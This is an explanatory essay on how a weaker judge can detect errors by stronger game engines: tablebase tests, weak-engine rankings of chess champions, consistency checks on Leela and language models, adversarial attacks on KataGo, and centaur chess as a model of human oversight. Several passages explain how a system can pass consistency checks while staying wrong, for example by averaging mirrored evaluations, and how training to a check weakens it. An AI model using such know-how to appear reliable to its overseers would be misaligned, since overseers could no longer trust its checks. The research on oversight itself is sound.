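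| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 2 (even) | 5 (odd) |

If any column is odd, the player to move can win by making every column even, which here means removing the whole heap of nine. The opponent must then change one heap, which makes at least one column odd again. The first player keeps making every column even until the board is empty.

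A programmer can turn this rule into a perfect player in a few lines of code. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested whether an AlphaZero-style program could learn it from self-play. Its value network could tell won positions from lost ones about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing.

The seven-heap program's Elo rating nevertheless rose for most of its training. It was beating its earlier versions even though it could still barely identify which side was winning. A supervisor who tracked only its results would have seen steady improvement.

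More search did not always help. In a five-heap position with 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, the only winning move is to take seven from the last heap. The policy gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight. Because the bonus U depends on the policy, the search tried the winning move in only about nine of some 4.2 million steps. Here the policy kept the search away from the answer, whereas Leela's failure in the pawn race came from misleading values.

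Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty of learning Nim to *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. If someone covers one heap, the others give no clue about who is winning. In chess, a position with a few squares covered usually still offers plenty of useful evidence. A network that learns by combining partial clues therefore has little to work with in Nim.

Two controlled experiments support this explanation. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables but kept the rest of the method. On five heaps, the tables found the best move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the networks. In the other experiment, they assigned each heap to one of the players, so that the best strategy was just to take one counter at a time. The program learned this version within ten rounds of training.

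Like Nim, Chomp offers both players the same moves, and its theory rests on the same mathematics. Yet a network learned to play Chomp perfectly from the start once it was trained on the solver's moves. This suggests that poor training signals were a large part of the problem in Chomp, rather than a limit on what the network could represent. Zhou and Riis also tested only one kind of network on Nim, and they do not claim that AlphaZero's method could never master the game.

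### From simple endings to full games

Zhou and Riis distinguish two kinds of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An *expert* finds the best move in every legal position. A champion doesn't need to understand most positions if it can steer play towards ones it knows.

There are two good reasons not to make too much of Leela's 423 errors. The tablebase tests count every legal position equally, including many that no sensible game would reach, whereas Leela trained to win whole games, so its errors might hardly ever change the result of a game. The small searches also made Leela weaker than it is in competition.

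Strong programs still make mistakes in full games. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when such programs play themselves, both sides win some of the games. With perfect play, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, so some of these games must include moves that gave up a win or a draw.

Other tests used Go endings that divide into separate regions, which a program can solve exactly and combine. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, played 120 positions that White should win by half a point. With 100 search steps per move, it lost 11 of them as White against the exact solver, while the solver won all 120 as White against KataGo. In another position, KataGo searched for 200,000 steps without finding the only winning move, and estimated its chance of winning at about a third. These positions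 came from problems in a book on the mathematics of Go endings, so they are probably harder than ordinary endings.

These results don't give an error rate for full games of chess. Leela made more errors with five pieces than with four, but that trend can't be reliably extended to 32 pieces. A level middlegame position may remain a draw after several inaccurate moves, whereas one wrong king move can lose a pawn ending. Value-losing moves could therefore be less common in some complicated positions than in simple ones.

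Occasionally, a position from a full game has an answer that anyone can check. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White could force mate in five with a quiet rook move. Leela's policy favoured a different rook move, and its search had not found the mate after more than a million steps. A conventional engine would normally find it almost at once. If the win had taken fifty moves, it might have been impossible to show that Leela had missed anything.

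## Finding a stronger player's errors without the answers

Without a tablebase, a judge weaker than the player can still learn something about the player's errors. The judge can grade thousands of moves, accept that many of the grades will be wrong, and rely on the average. Another method is to look for contradictions among a program's verdicts.

### Ranking world champions with a weaker program

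*Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) ranked the fourteen world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik by the quality of their moves. It judged the moves with Crafty, an open-source engine rated about 2620, well below the recent champions.

Crafty examined more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches, starting at move 12 because later champions knew far more opening theory than Steinitz did. It searched 12 half-moves ahead, or 13 in endgames, which kept 36 computers busy for over ten days. Each champion's score was an average loss per move, in pawns:

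mean loss = sum of |E(best move) − E(move played)| / number of moves

Here E is Crafty's evaluation, and the "best move" is the move Crafty rated highest. Guid and Bratko left out moves where both evaluations were more than two pawns from equality. A player who is winning easily may sensibly prefer a safe move to the best one, and a player who is losing may set a trap.

Champions who like complicated positions have more chances to go wrong, so Guid and Bratko also measured complexity. Crafty searched each position at every depth from 2 to 12. Each time its top move changed from one depth to the next, they added the gap between its best and second-best moves to the position's complexity. The last column below estimates what each champion would have lost if all had faced the same mix of simple and complex positions.

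| Champion | Mean loss | Average complexity | Expected loss at equal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.275 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.323 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.319 | 0.130 |
| Spassky | 0.133 | 0.295 | 0.139 |
| Petrosian | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.136 |
| Lasker | 0.137 | 0.357 | 0.138 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 0.380 | 0.137 |
| Alekhine | 0.140 | 0.353 | 0.139 |
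| Smyslov | 0.140 | 0.308 | 0.146 |
| Tal | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.146 |
| Botvinnik | 0.158 | 0.318 | 0.158 |
| Euwe | 0.178 | 0.355 | 0.175 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.410 | 0.222 |

José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first. He also had the simplest positions, and Kramnik overtakes him once complexity is equal.

To test whether Crafty was a credible judge, Guid and Bratko compared its scores with the game results. The difference between the two players' average losses had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the result. But any program that can recognise a lost position by the end of a game will produce a high correlation, even if it marks the wrong moves as errors. A decisive game starts near equality and ends with one side clearly lost, so the evaluation must drop somewhere, mostly on the loser's moves.

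### Riis's objection

Søren Riis, who later tested AlphaZero's method on Nim, thought it was absurd to judge players by the chess engine Crafty's scores. In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) argued that these scores measure how closely a player resembles Crafty, so the method would rank Crafty itself as the best player in the world. Much stronger engines would score worse because they would disagree with Crafty more often, and he expected Crafty to rank the top engines in roughly reverse order of strength.

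Riis supported this with moves from real games. In a game against Nigel Short in 2001, Garry Kasparov played a bishop move that may have been the only way to win. Crafty scored it as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its top twenty moves. Crafty also scored Bobby Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen as an error of 0.41 pawns, though it was the only clear win. Riis found no comparable case in which Crafty completely misjudged a move by Capablanca.

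Guid and Bratko's reply, which ChessBase printed below the review, used a small model. Suppose that each position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the program finds it with probability q. When either errs, they pick an inferior move at random, independently of each other. The program then agrees with the player with probability

p′ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n

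The first term covers positions where both find the best move, and the second covers positions where both happen to choose the same inferior move. The table below shows the results for n = 10 and a program that is right only 70% of the time. The last column is not in their reply but follows from the same assumptions.

| Player's true accuracy | Accuracy according to the program | Share of the program's objections that are right |
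|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63.3% | 26% |
| 80% | 56.6% | 45% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 58% |

All three players look much worse than they are, but they stay in the right order. The third player gains nothing from being as strong as the program. p′ rises with p whenever q is greater than 1/(n + 1), so in this model a program that found the best move in only one position in ten could still rank the players, given enough moves.

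### Why the average works and the single verdict doesn't

Although this program ranks these players correctly, it is unreliable on individual moves. When it marks a move by the best player as an error, it is wrong about three times out of four.

If we compare one move from the 90% player with one from the 80% player, the program will approve only the better player's move 27% of the time and only the worse player's move 21% of the time. Otherwise it will approve both or neither. After 100 moves each, the better player has the higher score about 83% of the time, and after 1,000 moves about 99.9% of the time. More moves help because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of moves, while the real difference between the players stays the same. Guid and Bratko had about 2,700 positions per champion.

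A supervisor can therefore use a weak judge to decide which of two systems is better overall, but still not know whether to accept a particular move that a system recommends. Collecting more verdicts on other moves doesn't help, and neither does running the same program again, since it will usually give the same answer.

### When the judge and the player share a bias

The model assumes that the player and the program make independent mistakes. Riis in effect denied this, and even slight dependence can reverse a ranking.

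Suppose that one position in ten requires a deep sacrifice, and that the program always chooses a natural but inferior move instead. Player A finds the best move 80% of the time in every kind of position. Player B does equally well in ordinary positions but finds only 20% of the sacrifices, so B's overall accuracy is 74%. When either player misses a sacrifice, they play the same inferior move as the program. The program therefore agrees with B on 59% of moves and with A on only 53%, even though A is the more accurate player. Adding more games would make this wrong ranking more certain.

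Crafty's scores also have a bias that doesn't depend on how closely a player resembles the program. Crafty prefers the move it evaluates highest, so the loss on a move can never be negative. When a champion plays the best move and Crafty wrongly prefers another, the champion's loss goes up, and no opposite error can give the champion a bonus for a good move. This conflicts with the argument in *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) that small errors cancel out in the average. The ranking still holds if the bias adds about the same amount to everyone's score. But it probably adds more in complicated positions, where Crafty is more likely to be wrong, and this would favour Capablanca over Mikhail Tal.

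Guid and Bratko tested the objection in a follow-up with Aritz Perez, scoring the champions at every search depth from 2 to 12 half-moves. They concluded that a stronger program or deeper search was unlikely to change the order of two players whose scores differed significantly (Guid, Perez and Bratko, 2008). *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports that Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz kept their places at every depth. In 100 samples of 500 positions each, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. Three stronger engines also ranked Capablanca ahead of Euwe and Euwe ahead of Steinitz.

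The rankings were less stable for players with similar scores. Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines of its day, reversed Crafty's order of Karpov and Kasparov and rated Fischer considerably higher than Crafty had. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that the ranking varied with search depth and calls Crafty's ability to rank players stronger than itself counterintuitive. Guid and Bratko accept that a program's style may affect the rankings, but only to a limited extent.

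These results count against the idea that Capablanca won merely because he played like Crafty, but they are weaker evidence that he was the most accurate champion. Haworth, Biswas and Regan point out in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* that chess engines tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among four engines does not amount to four independent confirmations. Riis had also predicted that stronger engines would still favour safe positional players, and changing the engine cannot remove a bias that all engines share.

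Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, used weaker engines to judge stronger ones, with a loss measure that, unlike Crafty's, can go below zero. The top engines all had negative losses, meaning their moves turned out better than the judges' estimates for the best move. Ismail takes this as a sign that the player was stronger than the judge. That could be a useful warning to a supervisor, but the scores are hard to compare. Rybka 3 scored slightly better than Torch, a far stronger engine from 2023.

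### Ratings computed from moves

Players' results offer a way to check a judge without relying on engines. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), by Guy Haworth and Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, used them to turn move quality into a rating. It analysed over 6,000 games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings, in groups from 1600 to 2700. The judge was Rybka 3 at a depth where its strength was probably about 2650 to 2700, so it was far stronger than most of the players but no stronger than the best group.

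Their main improvement on the champions study was to consider all the reasonable moves in a position, where Guid and Bratko had used only the move played and the engine's favourite. Let δᵢ be how much worse move i is than the best move, in pawns, after an adjustment that shrinks differences when one side is far ahead. The model first gives each move a weight

yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

and then finds probabilities that add up to 1 and satisfy pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where p₀ is the probability of the best move. The number s measures how well a player tells slightly inferior moves from the best one, and c how consistently the player avoids bad moves. A lower s means a better player.

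For example, a position might have three moves, with the second and third 0.1 and 0.5 pawns worse than the first. If c is 0.5 and s is 0.07, near the strong end of the fitted range, a player chooses them with probabilities of about 69%, 30% and 0.5%. For a weaker player with s = 0.16, the probabilities are about 61%, 34% and 5%. The weaker player chooses the best move almost as often, but is about ten times as likely to choose the worst.

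Regan and Haworth found a smooth relation between Elo ratings and the fitted numbers. This is better support than agreement between engines, because Elo ratings come from game results. They also found little or no inflation in ratings since the 1970s.

Moves are much more plentiful than results. Regan (2012) notes that a professional might play 50 games in a year, which is a tiny sample, but make about 1,500 important decisions in them. Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, describes a larger project by Jean-Marc Alliot, who had a strong engine analyse over two million positions from champions' games. Alliot used the analysis to predict matches between players of different eras, such as a 57–43 win for Magnus Carlsen over Vasily Smyslov.

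Regan's best-known use of these methods is to assess accusations of cheating. He recalls in *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026) that he had resisted working on computer chess until a cheating allegation at the 2006 world championship. A mistaken verdict does real harm, and Haworth and colleagues give a good example of evidence that could mislead. In a 1980 game against Jan Timman, Walter Browne played 23 moves in a row that Stockfish 3.0 rated best or equal best, though he could not have had an engine nearly that strong. The full model, which accounts for the alternatives at each move, shows that the game was unusually forcing. Browne's agreement with the engine was less than half a standard deviation above the expected level, and an accusation needs at least 2.75 standard deviations.

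Haworth and colleagues conclude that Crafty's shallow analysis is good enough to rank the champions accurately but not to rate them.

### Checks that need no answers

A judge who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes still prove that a program has made a mistake. If an engine rates a position as winning and its mirror image as level, even a beginner can see that at least one rating is wrong.

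Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

The x's are inputs and f is the program. P is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, such as "the second board is a mirror image of the first". Q is a relation that must hold between the correct answers when P does, such as "the two values are equal". If P holds and the program's outputs break Q, at least one of the outputs is wrong.

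The size of the contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If both boards have the true value V, then

|f(x₁) − V| + |f(x₂) − V| ≥ |f(x₁) − f(x₂)|

so when two evaluations differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more. The judge still can't tell which.

Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero, using 400 search steps per position:

- *Position mirroring.* If White and Black swap places and everything else stays equivalent, the value for the player to move stays the same.
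- *Board transformations.* Without pawns or castling, the direction of the board doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting it keeps the value.
- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value.
- *Recommended moves.* An evaluation is meant to assume best play, so it should hardly change after the program's own recommended move.

The researchers used 200,000 random positions for the board transformations and 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for each of the other checks. The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluations differed by more than each threshold, on Leela's scale from −1 to +1.

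| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 | Over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The small differences are not very interesting, because evaluations of 0.10 and 0.16 both suggest a probable draw and Leela would often choose the same move either way. Differences of over 0.5 are serious but rare. They occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 random positions and about 120 of the 400,000 tested with recommended moves.

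In one of these cases, the check exposed a blunder. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force mate. Usually the check reveals only a wrong estimate, and an engine can misjudge a position and still play it correctly.

The rows don't compare the checks fairly. For board transformations, Fluri and colleagues tried several versions of each position and recorded the largest difference, which gave Leela more chances to fail. Mirroring was probably too easy a test. Leela's network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped version are almost identical inputs. The network will repeat most of its errors on both, and mirroring won't reveal them.

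Stockfish also failed all four checks in some positions, though it was usually consistent. Its scores use a different scale, so the failure rates do not show which engine is more reliable.

### More search, and a search for failures

Leela became more consistent with more search, but slowly. In the recommended-move test, the share of differences over 0.05 fell from 19.5% at 400 search steps to 6.5% at 3,200, and the share over 0.25 fell from about 0.2% to 0.03%. Eight times as much search thus reduced failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If the trend at the 0.05 threshold continued, a tenfold reduction would take nearly 80 times as much search.

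*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises a more encouraging result for Stockfish. One team had found inconsistencies in a set of over 40,000 positions when Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves ahead. A second team reproduced them, but found far fewer with deeper searches and with positions from real games. For each position, the inconsistencies disappeared once the search was deep enough.

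Random testing mostly checks positions the program handles well, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm. It repeatedly keeps the positions where the program is most inconsistent and alters or combines them to look for larger inconsistencies. The researchers compared it with random search on 50,000 positions, with Leela using 1,600 steps.

| Method | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
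|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic algorithm, first run | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic algorithm, second run | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Genetic algorithm, third run | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random search, and the second run did even better at the highest threshold shown. The algorithm found fewer small differences, but this matters little because it was looking for large ones. Its failure rates don't measure how often Leela goes wrong in ordinary games, because it selects strange positions. They do show that a random sample with no serious failures is poor evidence that none exist.

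KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level, yet Hu and colleagues cite work in which programs trained specifically to beat it did so by inducing serious blunders. In 2024 another team tested three defences against such programs. Some stopped the known opponents, but newly trained ones beat all three. Fluri and colleagues report that other researchers found weaknesses in Go programs by comparing boards that should be equivalent.

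These defeats show that average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. KataGo's rating accurately summarized thousands of games against ordinary opponents, but it did not reflect this weakness.

### Consistency in language models

Language models are much less consistent than chess engines. Hu and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of positions that should receive matching evaluations. Newer models have since replaced these models.

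The worst results came from rotating pawnless positions by 180 degrees. No model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs of original and rotated positions. The models often misread the rotated board. They declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, nearly always on the grounds that the position was illegal, though none was. In 818 cases they reported that one side had more than one king. Castling was allowed in 223 of the original positions but in none of the rotated ones, which may have affected the evaluations but can't explain the extra kings.

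Refusals can make a model look more consistent than it is. The average difference on rotated boards left out refusals and claims of forced mate. GPT-5.1 had the largest average difference, but it had answered both halves of 366 pairs. DeepSeek Chat appeared much better, based on only 32 pairs. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting what happened to every pair.

On the other tests, ranking the models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy measured against Stockfish, except that the top two swapped places. This suggests that consistency can help compare systems without an answer key, although six models is a small sample.

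Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast events that had not yet happened. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Prompting it to consider the opposite question first reduced this to 2.9%, but the share of questions where rewording changed the forecast by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If developers train a system to pass a particular check, passing it becomes weaker evidence that the system is reliable.

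### Errors that pass the check

A program that rated every chess position as a draw would be useless, but it would pass all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks.

A programmer can just as easily make a real engine pass the consistency check. Suppose an engine rates a drawn position at 0.6 and its mirror image at 0.2. The programmer can make it evaluate both boards and report the average, 0.4, for each. The two evaluations now agree, but both are still wrong. Averaging may well improve the engine overall, but it removes the judge's only way to spot the remaining errors.

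The language models provide a real example. Kimi K2 Turbo had the smallest average difference between mirrored boards, at 0.95 pawns. Its evaluations of the original boards differed from Stockfish's by an average of almost four pawns, which was worse than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of its error must have been much the same on both boards. (The averages leave out pairs it didn't answer, so they flatter it somewhat.)

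The important unknown is therefore how many errors a consistency check misses. Tablebases could measure this. A researcher would take random positions with at most seven pieces, ask an engine to evaluate each one and its mirror image, and convert the evaluations into verdicts of win, draw or loss using fixed cutoffs. Looking up the true value would then sort the pairs:

| The engine's two verdicts | Consistency check | Tablebase |
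|---|---|---|
| Both right | passes | no error |
| One right, one wrong | fails | error |
| Both wrong, but different | fails | error |
| Both wrong in the same way | passes | error |

The share of faulty pairs that the check misses is the number in the last row divided by the sum of the last three rows. If 1,000 pairs contained an error and 700 of them had the same wrong verdict twice, the check would miss 70%.

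Neither Fluri and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues made this measurement. Fluri and colleagues used random boards with eight pieces, one more than the complete tables cover, and game positions with at least ten. Hu and colleagues used Stockfish as their reference. Repeating the board transformations with three pieces on each side would bring the positions within the tables' range.

The main difficulty would be finding enough errors. With 300 faulty pairs, a researcher could estimate a share of 70% to within about five percentage points. In the pawn endings, Leela erred in one position in 11,200 at 400 steps. If the engine erred as rarely, finding 300 faulty pairs would take up to 3.4 million positions, fewer than Haque and colleagues tested.

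The result would apply to small endings, and the share might be quite different on a full board. An engine that misses a win because the winning line is too long to search will probably miss it in the mirrored position too, while one that misjudges an unfamiliar arrangement of pieces may do better when it is mirrored. A researcher could at least report the two kinds of error separately, since the tables also record how long each win takes.

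## Human and engine playing as a team

In *centaur* chess, a person consults an engine during the game. The person is usually the weaker player but makes the final decisions, as a human supervisor of an AI system would. If these teams beat the same engines playing alone, the person must be adding something.

Ciancarini and Pareschi separate two gains that people often confuse. Let P(H) be the person's performance alone, P(A) the engine's, and P(H+A) the team's:

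augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

A beginner who copies every engine move gets a great deal of augmentation, because they play far better than they would alone, but no synergy, because they play no better than the engine. According to a 2024 meta-analysis that Ciancarini and Pareschi cite, people in human–AI experiments did better with AI help on average, but the teams did not outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone.

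Even synergy doesn't prove that the person is overseeing the engine. The person might help by preparing a good opening, by choosing well between two engines that disagree, or by noticing and rejecting a bad engine move. Only the last of these is oversight, and the result of a game doesn't show which of them happened.

### Advanced Chess in León

Garry Kasparov thought that people and computers had complementary weaknesses, so in 1998 he played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could use a computer. He called it Advanced Chess. His opponent was Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier in ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they tied 3–3. (Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, a scathing column in the Independent, names Kasparov as the winner and mentions a five-minute playoff that was too fast for laptops.)

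Looking back in 2010, Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, but the match had only six games. If he had a 50% chance of winning each game, a 40% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing, with or without computers, he would still score three points or fewer in about one match in eight. Because both players had engines, the match also could not show whether either team was better than an engine alone.

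### Two amateurs win in 2005

The first big *freestyle* tournament, held online in 2005, let entrants use any help they liked, so teams of humans and engines played against engines alone. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives the scores from the main stage, which had 43 entrants. Most people expected Hydra, a chess supercomputer, to win.

| Entrant | Who chose the moves | Score out of 8 |
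|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with three computers | 6.5 |
| V_Dobrov | A grandmaster and a colleague, with computers | 5.5 |
| Dieb Fritz | Ordinary engines on a fast server, alone | 5 |
| Ares01 | Hydra on 32 processors, with some human help | 4 |
| Zor_champ | Hydra on 16 processors, alone | 3.5 |

ZackS won the knockout stage, beating Vladimir Dobrov's team 2.5–1.5 in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that the team was Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen from New Hampshire, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398.

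Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer and strong humans with a worse process. People have quoted this ever since as a general lesson about working with computers.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain ZackS's result. If all entrants were equally good and half of all games were draws, a given entrant would score 6.5 or more out of 8 about 1% of the time, so at least one of the 43 entrants would do so in about a third of such tournaments. But ZackS had also scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier, and under the same assumptions the chance of a given entrant scoring at least 12.5 out of 15 across both events is about 1 in 6,000. Some of ZackS's early opponents were weak, which makes the score less impressive, but the two amateurs clearly ran a good team.

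It is harder to say why the process Kasparov admired worked well. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Stephen and his teammate describe picking a few candidate moves, dividing the analysis between them, and comparing the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They also prepared openings extensively. Stephen had played over 10,000 engine games on the server, and against Dobrov he used a line he had tested in hundreds of them. When his preparation ran out on move 18, he thought Black might already be lost in practice.

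In the same game they overrode their engines on move 23. Nearly every engine wanted to advance a pawn, but they moved their queen to make Black misplace his queen, then advanced the pawn on the next move. Nobody can tell from the result whether the override helped, did nothing or was a small mistake that Dobrov failed to punish.

The tournament provides better evidence that teams were stronger than engines. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and only one was an engine playing alone. The number of titled players also suggests that chess skill was still useful. Hydra's failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because eight games are a small sample and the operators had installed the 32-processor version only two days before the event, without fully testing it.

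Testing Kasparov's claim properly would have required entering ZackS's computers a second time without the two amateurs, and pairing the same grandmasters with different working methods. Nobody did that, so this one tournament supports the claim that a good process can make up for a lot of chess skill, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

### What happened as engines improved

The organisers held eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that in the sixth, a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first of 112 entrants in the stage before the final. But it came sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. The winning team included Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka and presumably knew better than anyone when to distrust it.

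Kenneth Regan tried to compare the moves instead of the results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to grade 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines from the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often agreed with Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error per move was slightly higher than the engines'.

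Neither measure settles the question. A team that plays the move several engines agree on will tend to match another engine, whether or not the move is best. But the engines with the lowest average errors played in matches with longer time limits than the freestyle events.

By then some people expected the advantage to disappear. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) rated a competent person with a computer above the computer alone, but suggested that a turning point might be near.

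The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allows a more direct comparison. Its 30 entrants all played each other, and before each round they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, lost 13 and drawn 59 (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*).

That is a score of 56%, but the centaurs played White more often, which is an advantage. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Weighting the colours equally gives 54%, equivalent to a lead of about 30 Elo points. If centaurs and engines had been equally strong, chance would have produced a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

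Against a private engine running on very powerful hardware, the centaurs had 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws, so their whole lead came from games against other engines. Since 20 of their 24 wins were with White, Nickel concluded that most of their advantage came from the opening and nearly vanished without it. If so, the centaurs won mainly by preparing well, which is a different skill from catching an engine's mistakes.

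### Errors that people caught, missed and made

One game from 2014 shows what catching an engine's mistake could look like. Black had a winning queen check on move 34, but several engines rated both the check and the simpler rook move that Black played as draws. The win depended on giving up a rook for an advantage that appeared about ten moves later. In Nickel's tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check. Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to rate Black's position as even slightly better.

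Nickel then played the check and the next few obvious moves by hand. From there, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute. A person who suspected that the attack was promising could therefore have exposed the engine's mistake without calculating the win. The player with Black trusted the evaluations instead. His opponent, whose Komodo engine was analysing the check, saw the danger.

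The people also made their own mistakes. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists seven games in which an entrant clicked the wrong square or typed the wrong move, which clearly changed the result in at least three of them. One player resigned a playable position in time trouble because he wrongly thought he had blundered. Molina also lists two engine bugs and a game in which White lost a position that the tablebase gives as a draw.

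Nickel also describes some less visible drawbacks of having a person operate the engine. An automatic engine keeps analysing while its opponent thinks and loses no time to handling. A person may also interrupt an engine just before it finds the right move.

The winner, Intagrand, was a team of four that included a specialist in opening databases, and it finished a point ahead of the field. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes the runner-up as one man who rented powerful computers and compared three engines. In both cases, much of the human work took place before the game or consisted of managing software.

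### Correspondence chess and the argument about draws

Regan notes that the International Correspondence Chess Federation does not forbid engines in its championships, though even finalists regarded their use as a grey area. Players in correspondence chess have far longer for each move, which makes it easier for a person to steer an engine through a position, as Nickel did. It also gives the engine time to correct itself.

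Arguments about whether people still contribute usually rely on draws. In the 2014 freestyle event, 72.5% of games between centaurs were drawn, against 61% of games between centaurs and engines. Sceptics can argue that the engines play so well that people have nothing left to add, while supporters can reply that both sides had a competent person, so their contributions cancelled out.

The draw rate in a correspondence championship would be the same whether or not people improved on their engines' play. A decisive game doesn't help much either, because it shows that one side made a mistake but not whether the person or the engine was responsible. Every entrant is a person, and the results don't distinguish someone who simply relays an engine's first choice from someone who works on every move for days. To find out what people contribute, organisers would have to enter some engines alone, with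 the same hardware and thinking time.

The Algorithmic Bridge takes the sceptical view, placing chess at the last stage of a scale it quotes. On that scale, AI first beats the best human and later becomes "ultrahuman", meaning that no human can improve its results. Ciancarini and Pareschi are more cautious. They cite 2023 research on ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments, which found that chess skill predicted success less well once strong engines were involved, while skill at selecting and tuning engines began to matter.

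The sceptics are probably right about choosing individual moves. The centaurs' lead was already small in 2014, and engines have become much stronger since. This is an inference from the trend, though. A person who chooses the opening or buys the hardware may also still affect the result.

### When overriding an engine pays

The judge who reviewed Leela's pawn endings would probably have done more harm than good by overruling it. A simple model shows how good an engine has to be before that happens. Suppose a fraction e of the engine's moves are value-losing. The person catches a fraction d of these and finds a sound replacement for a fraction r of the ones they catch. They also override a fraction f of the engine's good moves, and a fraction h of those replacements are value-losing. The team makes fewer errors than the engine only if

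e × d × r > (1 − e) × f × h

The left side is the rate of errors repaired and the right side is the rate of errors added. Take a person who catches half the errors and repairs 60% of those. This person overrides only 2% of good moves, and spoils the position in a tenth of those cases. Over 10,000 moves:

| Engine's errors alone | Errors repaired | Errors added | Team's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 19 | 369 |
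| 100 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 20 | 21 |

This person stops being useful once the engine makes fewer than about one error in 150 moves. In practice this would happen sooner, because a better engine's remaining errors are harder to catch. Ciancarini and Pareschi call such a person an "asymmetric error channel", who has many more chances to spoil the engine's choices than to improve them.

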